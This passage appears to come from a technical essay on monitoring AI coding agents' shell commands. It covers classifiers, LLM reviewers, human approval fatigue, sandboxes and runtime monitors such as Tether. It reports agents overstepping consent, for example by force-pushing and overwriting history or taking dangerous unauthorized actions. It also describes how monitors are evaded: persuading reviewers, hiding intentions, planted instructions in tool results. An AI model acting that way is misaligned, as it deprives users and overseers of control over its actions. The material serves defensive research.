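But the kernel's safety now depends on those 5,000 lines too. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker. For instance, it accepted some proof steps without checking them. Some of the bugs could lead the kernel to accept an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, has a computer-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted every one that BCF's checker accepted and 16 more valid ones, and it was 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel. Its guarantee still depends on the eBPF verifier to construct the right formula and on the C compiler to translate the checker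 correctly.

### Making an agent's command easier to verify

The eBPF verifier and Native Client can refuse everything they can't verify because they accept only a restricted language that can still express most useful programs. Proof-carrying code requires whoever wants a program to run to show that it is safe. A monitor for agents can use both ideas.

Restricting the language seems to suit capable agents well, since they can rewrite a command in seconds and an inconvenient style is little burden to them. The frontier models in Li's tests of ShellPlan, for example, handled its strict subset of Bash well.

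Moving the burden of proof is less straightforward. Take the command from the first section that writes "done" to a file whose name comes from a remote server. The agent can't prove that this command is safe, because the server might really reply with the path of the password file. However, it can change the command so that the reply no longer matters:

```
case "$target" in
  notes.txt|todo.txt) echo "done" > "$target" ;;
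esac
```

The write now happens only if the name is `notes.txt` or `todo.txt`. An analyzer that handles `case` can verify this without knowing what the server sent. The monitor can then allow the command if the policy permits both writes and neither name is a link to another file. The agent has supplied the missing evidence in the code itself, much as Native Client's compiler did by adding an instruction before each jump.

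Full formal proofs would be harder to justify for most shell commands. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, point out that a proof covers only one version of a program, so newly generated code needs new evidence each time. An eBPF program may run for months after a single check, but an agent may use a command only once. Hu and colleagues also warn that a proof does not reveal when one of its assumptions is false. For irreversible effects, they prefer that generated code only propose each effect and that a trusted component check and perform it. Their position paper has no implementation or measurements, but the objection about repeated proofs still applies to agents' commands.

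### What strict restrictions cost agents

Davidovich and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on how agents cope with refusals, although their study did not refuse actions for being opaque. The operating system enforced fixed restrictions while the agents worked, as a sandbox does. Under the strictest policy, the agents could reach only 205 listed internet domains and the service that ran the model. They could write only to the working directory and a few temporary and cache directories, and they had no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they saw only ordinary error messages when it blocked them.

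The success rates of all twelve agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and their average costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the policy made seven tasks impossible. Each agent attempted each task only three times per policy, so small differences between agents mean little.

Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, on each of two tasks 100 times with the restrictions and 100 times without. When the task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler, the success rate stayed at about 84%, but the median cost per run was 2.9 times as high with the restrictions. The other task required the machine-learning library Caffe and a set of images. With the restrictions, its success rate fell from 90% to 29%, and its median cost was 3.0 times as high. Failed runs cost about as much as successful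 ones. After reading all 200 restricted runs, the researchers attributed 97% of the increase in cost to workarounds, in which the agent gave up the blocked approach and rebuilt its tools from source code or looked for substitute data.

The cost of the policy depended mostly on whether it blocked the usual way of doing the task. Davidovich and colleagues tested this by running the benchmark's own solutions under the strict policy:

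| Benchmark's own solution | Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success with restrictions | Average cost with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times as high |
| Fails, but another solution exists | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times as high |

An operator could run a similar test before introducing a monitor by giving it a log of harmless commands from past work. Refused commands that have no simple alternative would probably cause most of the added burden.

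A workaround can also change the result of a task. In one statistics task, the agents needed a package for the programming language R. In 31 of 36 runs, the policy blocked the main sources for R packages, and the agents tried others until they found the package in a permitted one. Nearly all runs then produced correct estimates. But the agents had installed the package in private directories, where a new R session couldn't find it, so every run failed the final test. A user might have discovered this only when trying to repeat the calculation.

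Refusing a command because it is opaque should often set the agent back less than other refusals do, because the agent may only have to write the same command more plainly. But if a task requires an installer that the analyzer has no rule for, rewriting the command that starts it doesn't help. Unless a reviewer can approve the installer, the agent has to find another way to get the software, as the agents in this study did.

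## Escalating: who decides what the analyzer cannot

A monitor can pass an action it can't analyze to a reviewer instead of refusing it. Coding agents often do this in several steps. A static analyzer goes first, a language model reviews what the analyzer can't settle, and a person decides whatever is left. Each reviewer is slower than the one before but has more information. The analyzer has the command and some information about the machine, the language model also has part of the conversation, and the person knows what they wanted.

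This order keeps the average check fast. In the main test of *CARE*, only 23 of 549 commands went to the language model. Half of the commands took less than a quarter of a millisecond to check, while the slowest 1% took more than 50 milliseconds.

The order also limits which errors a later reviewer can correct, because the reviewer receives only the actions that earlier stages held back. It can correct a false alarm by releasing a harmless command that the analyzer couldn't prove safe, but it can't correct a miss, because it never sees the harmful commands that earlier stages allowed. It can also add misses by releasing harmful commands that would otherwise have been refused.

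### The Shell Reviewer

In Bionic, commands that the Shell Judge does not approve go to the Shell Reviewer, a language model that runs in its own session alongside the agent's. According to LM Studio, it rates each command on three scales:

| Scale | Question | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | How dangerous is the command in the worst case? | Low, high, too destructive |
| Authorization | Did the user say they wanted it? | Explicitly no, neutral, explicitly yes |
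| Correctness | Does it contain obvious mistakes? | Any errors the reviewer notices |

A fixed procedure turns the ratings into a decision. A low-risk command runs unless the user has explicitly ruled it out. A high-risk command runs only if there is evidence that the user wanted it; otherwise, Bionic asks the user. A command that would delete the whole home directory never runs, even with the user's permission, because it is too destructive.

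The developers don't tell the Shell Reviewer which ratings a command needs, or even that the ratings decide whether it runs. They had observed that a reviewer that knows this tends to side with the agent and approve whatever seems necessary for the user's task. Asking the model only how dangerous a command is should reduce this bias. LM Studio gives no measurements of the effect, and the developers concede that a capable agent could work out the procedure or read their article about it.

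The correctness scale exists because the reviewer sometimes noticed a mistake in a command, often in its PowerShell quoting, but had no way to report it. Bionic now passes the reviewer's remarks on such mistakes to the agent.

A static analyzer is least able to judge whether an action was authorized. For example, `git push --force-with-lease` can replace the history of a branch on a server. Whether that is acceptable depends on the branch and on whether the user asked for it, and the command's text does not show what the user asked for. The Shell Reviewer therefore receives the user's messages. It also receives the agent's messages, because a user's reply such as "OK, go for it" is unclear without the proposal it answers. The developers leave out the results of tool calls, since a file or web page could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer.

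### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model takes over most of the user's approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project directory go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a two-stage classifier.

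The first stage answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it wants to block an action, the second stage receives the same input and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both errors with and without the second stage:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses in 52 real cases | Misses in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
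| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from the work of Anthropic's own employees. In the 52 cases, Claude tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorized, and either an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the real miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

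The table also reveals how well the second stage distinguishes between the actions it receives. Let m be the share of dangerous actions that it releases after the first stage has flagged them. Then

0.066 + 0.934m = 0.17,

so m is about 11%. Of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, the second releases about 95%, since only 0.4 of the original 8.5 percentage points remain.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 9 of them and 849 harmless ones. Both stages together would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore prevents about 800 false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action, which is worthwhile unless the agent has access to something irreplaceable.

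In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting history, which the user had not asked for. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

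The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Unlike the Shell Reviewer, it does not receive the agent's messages, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic added those messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the test of unauthorized actions. When Anthropic gave it only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

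Leaving out the tool results has a drawback too. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and it cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

### How few decisions reach a person

Codex's Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox, so most actions need no review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with a snapshot from OpenAI's internal use:

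- 10,000 actions = 9,280 inside the sandbox + 720 for review
- 720 reviewed = 713 approved + 7 denied
- 7 denied = 4 where the agent found a safer way + 3 where it stopped and asked the user

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts. With Auto-review there were 3, or 240 times fewer.

The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. On synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of harmful actions by overeager agents and 99.3% of actions that followed an attacker's planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, because their own testers found ways to mislead it. It also does not defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look benign, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not review actions.

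In the usability test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. It therefore rarely interrupts work that users were content to let through. This is good evidence of few false alarms only if the users had looked at the requests before approving them.

### Does a person settle the matter?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested human approval, which people often treat as the final safeguard. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

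The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a tester review everything the classifier allowed would have stopped only 6 more commands out of 116. Letting the testers overrule the classifier's blocks would have been much worse, because they approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. A person who gets only a few prompts a day, and knows that the classifier blocked the command, would presumably look more closely. Escalation relies on this arrangement, but the experiment did not test it.

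The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habit is the obvious explanation, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their comments per review fell by 22%. In the same repositories, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell over the months of the study. Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents' code had improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

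Anthropic's experiment has important limits. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each saw only one planted command. Anthropic also makes the product that came out ahead, and it gives no false alarm rates for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about opaque ones, which a person may find even harder to judge.

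Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a language model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on. This is consistent with the experiment, since studying one planned change to a database is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently can be critical when a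 decision seems to need it.

### Warnings that people stop reading

Makers of static analyzers have long known that people ignore a tool that warns too often. In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) asked 375 developers at Microsoft what share of false warnings they would tolerate. 90% would accept 5% false warnings, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. The designers of Coverity, a commercial bug finder, aimed to keep false warnings below 20% for their established checks, and they usually chose raising fewer false warnings over finding more bugs.

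Google set a stricter limit for Tricorder, the platform that shows analyzers' warnings to its programmers during code review. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it, even if it is correct. They allow fewer than 10% of warnings to be effective false positives. Developers can click a button to mark a warning as not useful, and if such clicks reach 10% of all responses to an analyzer, its author must show progress in improving it. Above 25%, Google may switch the analyzer off. When the paper was written, the rate of these clicks across all analyzers was typically about 5%.

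These percentages are shares of all warnings, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of all harmless actions. In the example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, the two-stage classifier blocked 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so 83% of its blocks were false alarms. That rate is tolerable in Claude Code because the agent can often find another way after a block, without involving the user. Permission prompts do involve the user, and if users are mostly right to approve 97% of them, then about 97% are false alarms by the standard that Christakis and Bird used, a rate at which few developers would keep reading an analyzer's warnings.

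Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of showing a finding to a person. It was written for code review, but it fits permission prompts as well:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Suppose checking a prompt takes 3 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes through lost concentration. If 3% of prompts concern a harmful action, a prompt is worthwhile only if stopping such an action saves at least 4.4 hours on average. If a better filter raises the share to 17%, the required saving falls to 42 minutes. Like the earlier example for Chow's rule, the formula assumes that the person recognizes the harm, but the testers mostly did not recognize it.

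Even correct warnings can waste people's attention. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of engineers went through 3,954 warnings from the bug finder FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but unimportant. Google's developers also ignored compiler warnings, so the company turned some checks into errors that stop the program from compiling, but only those with practically no false alarms.

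An action monitor can't solve the problem by dropping its less certain warnings. A bug that an analyzer misses may surface later in testing, and Google can easily release a fix for most of its software, but a database deleted because a monitor failed to flag the action may be gone for good. Even for ordinary bugs, the developers whom Christakis and Bird surveyed were almost evenly split, with 49.3% preferring fewer false alarms and 50.7% preferring to find more real problems. To ask people less often without missing more harmful actions, the monitor has to settle more actions correctly before they reach a person, for example with a more precise analyzer.

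Telling users to be more careful does not seem to be enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The survey gives no evidence that awareness makes developers more careful, though it doesn't show that awareness makes them careless either.

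### Giving the reviewer something new to go on

A second reviewer with the same information as the first may just make different mistakes. CARE's language model receives the command and the analyzer's evidence, but not the user's request or the conversation. Adding the model reduced false alarms from 6 to 3 among 329 harmless commands, which could be chance. The developers also tested 600 commands that a language model wrote when asked for attacks. With the analyzer alone, 37.3% of them got through and ran successfully, compared with 52.5% when the language model could overrule the analyzer's uncertain verdicts. One plausible reason, according to *CARE*, is that the same model wrote and judged the commands.

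Anthropic had more success by giving its classifier facts that a command's text does not contain. It now tells the classifier whether the destination of a push is public and, before `git reset --hard`, what uncommitted work the command would discard. Anthropic made improvements of this kind after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

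People need such facts too, but most approval prompts in production show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the source of this example, examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide.

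An analyzer can help even when its verdict is "unknown". For example, a prompt could show what the Shell Judge had worked out about a command, so that the user would only have to check one doubtful file name instead of a whole script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action.

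The wording matters as well. One of Google's checks warned programmers when they passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone reported the warning as wrong. It was right every time, but these programmers had assumed that the function accepted the usual formatting codes, when it accepted only `%s`. The complaints stopped after the developers added this fact to the message.

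### When nobody answers

An agent may need a decision while its user is asleep. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent stopped to ask 3 times in 10,000 actions. At that rate, if the stops are independent, the chance that the agent stops at least once is 26% in a run of 1,000 actions and 95% in a run of 10,000. Anyone who leaves an agent to work overnight therefore needs a rule for what it does when nobody answers its questions.

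When the reviewer rejects a command in Bionic, LM Studio asks the user instead of telling the agent, unless the command is too destructive. If the agent knew about the rejection, it might look for a more dangerous workaround. Bionic waits for the user's answer, so a single doubtful command can hold up a night's work.

When the classifier refuses an action, Claude Code tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer approach. The agent may also ask the user for permission. After repeated refusals, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. When it runs without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so it ends the process instead. Like Bionic, it never treats the lack of an answer as permission. But ending the process can leave a job half done, like the web service in the previous section that was waiting for a restart.

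One way to avoid this is to ask the user to approve a plan before work begins, as some agents do, instead of asking about each step. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people read them. But a plan seldom specifies the exact commands. When the agent later issues a command that the analyzer can't judge, a reviewer still has to decide whether the user's approval of the plan covers it. Claude Code's classifier misjudged this kind of consent more often than anything else.

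## Allowing opaque actions within limits

Suppose an agent tries to run a company's own installer, for which the analyzer has no rule. If the monitor refuses, the agent may spend hours trying workarounds, and a human reviewer who sees only a compiled file has little information to judge it by. But if the agent works in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection and no private data, the monitor can let the installer run without knowing what it does, because it could do little harm there.

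The case for allowing an opaque action therefore depends on safeguards outside the action's code, any of which can fail: limits on what the action can reach, a way to undo its effects, or a check of each effect as it happens.

### Limits on what an action can reach

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces while a program runs. Write B for the set of effects that the sandbox lets through. If the sandbox works, then for every action a that runs inside it,

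Eff(S, a) ⊆ B.

An analyzer with no information about a program has to predict ⊤. Inside a sandbox, B is also a sound prediction, and it requires no analysis. If the policy permits everything in B, the monitor can allow every action in the sandbox.

Codex works largely on this principle. OpenAI (2026) describes how it configures Codex for its own staff. The sandbox determines where Codex can write, whether it can reach the network, and which paths are protected. Administrators allow only a read-only mode and a mode that permits writing in the workspace. A network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Actions inside these limits run without review, and they made up 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot.

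If too many harmless actions still need review, OpenAI recommends correcting the boundary, for instance by letting Codex write to a scratch directory, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. This leaves the decision to a fixed rule, which isn't subject to fatigue or persuasion. But Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

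A sandbox does not protect what is inside it. If an agent is allowed to edit a payroll program, it can introduce an error that underpays everyone, even if it writes only to the permitted directory. It can also damage a database that it needs for its task. Nor does the sandbox limit what the agent's code does after leaving it. When the user installs the edited payroll program on the company's servers, the program runs with whatever access those servers have.

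### Effects that someone can undo

Anthropic lets edits inside the project directory skip Claude Code's classifier on the grounds that users can review them through version control. The monitor can identify which file an edit changes, but how the new code will behave when it runs may be opaque. Claude Code leaves that check until the agent runs the file, which is a separate action, and the classifier is instructed to judge the file's contents at that point. If the user or an automatic test system runs the file instead, the classifier isn't involved.

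Version control can restore only what someone has saved in it. A user who last made a commit in the morning can lose the afternoon's work if the agent overwrites it. Files that the project keeps out of version control, such as those holding passwords, have no saved version. Someone also has to notice the damage before other work depends on it.

Some effects can't be undone, however carefully anyone has prepared. If a program sends a file to another company, deleting the local copy doesn't remove the recipient's copy. Payments and emails raise similar problems. Anthropic included reversibility in the scale it used to grade harm in flagged sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 out of 10, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

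A monitor can make more effects reversible by running a command on a temporary copy of the files and keeping the changes only if they are acceptable. This doesn't help with messages to the outside world, which the monitor has to check before they are sent.

### What a monitor can enforce while a program runs

Checking an action during execution has a large advantage over predicting its effects, because much of the missing information is available by then. In `echo "done" > "$target"`, the analyzer may be unable to determine the value of `target`, but the operating system can identify the exact file when the shell tries to open it.

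Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce in this way. His monitor observes a program's steps and stops the program if the next step would violate the policy. It knows nothing about future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
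- Once a run has violated the policy, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file yet:

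| What has happened so far | Next step reads a file | Next step sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | Allow, and remember the read | Allow |
| A file read | Allow | Stop the program |

Schneider calls such a table of states and transitions a security automaton. It enforces the informal rule only if its designers have identified every way to read a file and every way to send a message, some of which may be deep inside the system.

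Secrecy itself doesn't meet the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a list of salaries and then sends the message "The meeting is at three". The message reveals something about the salaries only if the agent would have sent a different one had the salaries been different. A monitor can't tell this from a single run. Monitors that protect secrets therefore enforce a stricter policy, such as no sending after reading, which also stops the harmless message about the meeting. This is another form of over-approximation, and it also causes false alarms.

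The earlier rule that every request eventually gets an answer fails the third condition. Adding a deadline would let the monitor detect violations, but to enforce the deadline it must also be able to prevent them. It can't, because time keeps passing after it stops the program.

### Analysis, monitoring and rewriting compared

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared monitoring with two other methods. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs. Program rewriting changes the program before it runs, as Native Client's compiler did when it added an instruction before each computed jump.

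| Method | Policies it can enforce exactly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Those that a procedure can decide for every program in finite time | The program finishes within 100 steps |
| Monitoring | Also some whose violations show up during a run, in time to prevent them | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| Rewriting | Also some that no monitor can enforce | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

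The boot sector is the part of a disk that starts the computer. By Rice's theorem, no static analyzer can decide for every program whether it will ever write there. A monitor can prevent the write without answering that question, by stopping the program when it is about to write to the boot sector. The same is true of the password file in the first section's proof, so a policy can be easy to enforce even when it is undecidable whether a program will violate it.

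Static analysis can enforce the decidable policies. The policies that a monitor can enforce all belong to a larger class, the co-recursively enumerable policies. For each policy in this class, some procedure halts whenever a program violates the policy but may run forever if the program complies. A monitor can enforce every policy that a static analyzer can decide, because it can run the same analysis when the program starts.

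Monitoring has some disadvantages compared with static analysis. A static analyzer finds a violation before the program runs, while a monitor may find it after hours of work and have to undo a half-finished job. Monitoring also slows the program down.

Hamlen and colleagues found that some policies meet Schneider's conditions, including the added requirement that the monitor's check be computable, but still can't be enforced in time by any monitor. In their main example, adapted here to agents, an agent announces that it has finished with a test machine, and a scheduler immediately gives the machine to another agent. The policy is that an agent may make this announcement only if it will never use the machine again. A monitor can recognize a later use when it occurs, but by then two agents have the machine. If the scheduler can't take it back, the monitor would have had to predict, when the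 announcement was made, whether the first agent would use the machine again. The same difficulty arises when an agent sends data and the monitor learns only afterwards that the data was confidential.

A rewriter can sometimes enforce a policy without determining whether the program would violate it. In the secret file example, the rewriter changes the program so that every directory listing omits the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can. A sandbox that hides the user's passwords from an agent uses a similar idea. But Hamlen and colleagues prove that rewriting cannot enforce some policies, such as a requirement that a program halt on at least one input.

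### Proving what one can and checking the rest

Static analysis and run-time checks can also divide the work between them. Flanagan (2006), in *Hybrid Type Checking*, developed this for type checkers, the analyzers that verify that each part of a program receives the kind of value it expects. Ordinary type checkers deal with simple kinds such as "whole number". Flanagan's types can include any condition that a program can test. For example, the type

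{x : Int | 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 9}

contains only the whole numbers from 0 to 9. A function that prints a single digit could require an argument of this type. With conditions this general, no type checker can always decide whether an argument is acceptable, so Flanagan's has three responses:

| What the checker establishes | Example of an argument | Response |
|---|---|---|
| It always meets the condition | The number 7 | Accept the program unchanged |
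| It violates the condition | The number 12 | Reject the program |
| Neither | The result of a complicated calculation | Accept the program, but insert a check |

If the inserted check fails, the program stops before the function receives the bad value. If the program is correct, the check always succeeds and does not change the results.

Flanagan considers the obvious alternatives worse. If the checker rejected every program it couldn't decide about, programmers would struggle to predict which ones it would accept. If it accepted all the undecided programs without checks, some would violate their specifications while running.

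The method even works for an argument that is itself a function. The checker can't test such a function on every possible input, so it wraps the function and checks the inputs and result of each call. An action monitor can treat an unfamiliar program similarly, by checking files as the program opens them instead of trying to work out in advance which ones it might open.

If the analyzer couldn't determine the name in `$target`, a hybrid monitor would add a test to the write, like the `case` statement from the earlier example. The agent wouldn't have to rewrite anything, and the command would run normally if the server returned a permitted name.

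The value that makes a check fail also proves that the condition doesn't always hold. Flanagan suggests sending such values to the compiler's developers so they can improve the analysis. The developers of an action monitor could similarly use its log to find which unknown verdicts are worth a new rule.

A failed check, like a refusal, can leave a job half done. The monitor then needs a way to undo the finished steps or a script that can safely stop at any point.

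### Watching system calls

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) combines limits, reversal and run-time checks in a single monitor. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system, so the command can read the user's files but its changes go into the layer. As the command runs, Tether records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A proxy holds each outgoing network request until Tether has checked it. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it discards them.

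Tether also remembers where data came from. In this example, slightly shortened from the paper, `servers.csv` is a confidential inventory and `report.txt` is initially a harmless status report:

```
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com
cp servers.csv report.txt
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com
```

The first and third commands are identical, so an analyzer that looked only at their text could not tell them apart. Tether allows the first because the report is public. The second command copies the inventory over the report, so Tether marks `report.txt` as sensitive and then blocks the third.

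System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not how it used the data. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether assumes that information may have passed from one to the other, even if the script wrote only the date. The prediction is still an over-approximation, but it is based on one observed run instead of every possible run.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some runs contained only an ordinary task, and others also contained a harmful one. They gave the same runs to Claude Code's auto mode, first with its normal settings and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

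| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, normal settings | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

Tether's false alarm rate was 2.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena. With either setting, auto mode missed attacks inside scripts whose behaviour wasn't apparent from the command line. Running such scripts is an opaque action in the strict sense, and Tether could judge them because it monitored them as they ran.

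The perfect detection rate applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs with background processes and database operations, which Tether can recognize and block but does not yet model. They also excluded attacks that are harmful only because of their content, such as malicious changes to code in a file that the agent may edit. They report that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require a language model to inspect the content. Auto mode can at least attempt this, so the comparison leaves out the cases where it would have an advantage.

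The false alarm rate may also be understated, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing successive versions on runs from the benchmarks. A policy with 24 rules and many exceptions would probably block legitimate actions more often on unfamiliar work.

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files, as when a software package edits `/etc/passwd` during installation. Another 7 involved network hosts not named in the task description. An operator might well want to know about both kinds. The remaining 17 came from reads of secret or sensitive files, including broad searches. If an agent runs `grep -r` on the whole file system to find a word, `grep` opens every file it can, including those marked secret. If the secret files don't contain the word, nothing from them reaches the agent. But the system calls look the same either way, so Tether treats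 the agent as having read the secrets and blocks what it does next.

If 10 of every 10,000 runs were harmful, Tether would also interrupt about 465 harmless ones, so about 98% of its interruptions would be false alarms. Discarding a command's file changes leaves the files as they were, so these interruptions do less damage than stopping a command halfway. However, Tether can't undo a network request it has already forwarded if a later step of the same command triggers an interruption.

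Tether's guarantees also depend on correct tracing. Sistla and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove seven properties of their policy, including that secret data never reaches the agent. The proofs concern the simplified actions that Tether derives from system calls, such as "copy" and "upload", so they hold for the real machine only if Tether derives those actions correctly. In tests with an agent instructed to defeat the monitor, 40% of attacks succeeded against the first version and none against the third, after the researchers had repaired the gaps they found in the tracing.

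### Checking effects at the right level

Tether raises false alarms on `grep` because it checks effects at a lower level than the policy describes. The policy is about what the agent learns, but the system calls show only which files a program opened. Hu and colleagues discuss this problem in their proposal to check the effects of generated code instead of the code itself.

The example is a disk driver, the program that turns the operating system's requests into commands for the disk. A language model writes the driver and may rewrite it at any time. The driver can only propose commands, and the trusted component, called the mediator, carries out only those that agree with the original request.

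Suppose the operating system asks for data to be written to disk blocks 100 to 107, and the driver proposes writing it to blocks 200 to 207. Those blocks are valid addresses, and the data comes from the right place in memory, so a monitor that checks only permissions would allow the write. The mediator compares the proposed command with the original request, finds that the block numbers don't match, and rejects the command before the disk changes. If a model later generates a new driver, the mediator can check its proposals in the same way.

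This works only if the mediator can tell from an effect which operation it belongs to. A disk command specifies whether it is a read or a write. Changes to a file system are harder to interpret at the level of disk blocks, where the same write could be part of creating, deleting or renaming a directory. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking effects at the level the specification describes, and never below it. The mediator must also have access to all the information the specification refers to and be able to group effects into complete operations. Every effect must go through the mediator, and there must be a known list of each effect's possible outcomes.

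For an agent, this suggests checking an email where the mail tool receives the recipient and text, instead of reconstructing it from network traffic. Comparing an action with the original request is harder for agents. An operating system's request to its driver specifies exactly which blocks to write, but a user who asks an agent to "clean up my branches" hasn't specified which ones. A mediator could enforce firm limits on such a request, such as allowing the agent to delete only branches it created. But it would need the kind of judgment that language model reviewers provide to decide whether the user wanted a particular branch deleted.

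### Allowing by standing rule

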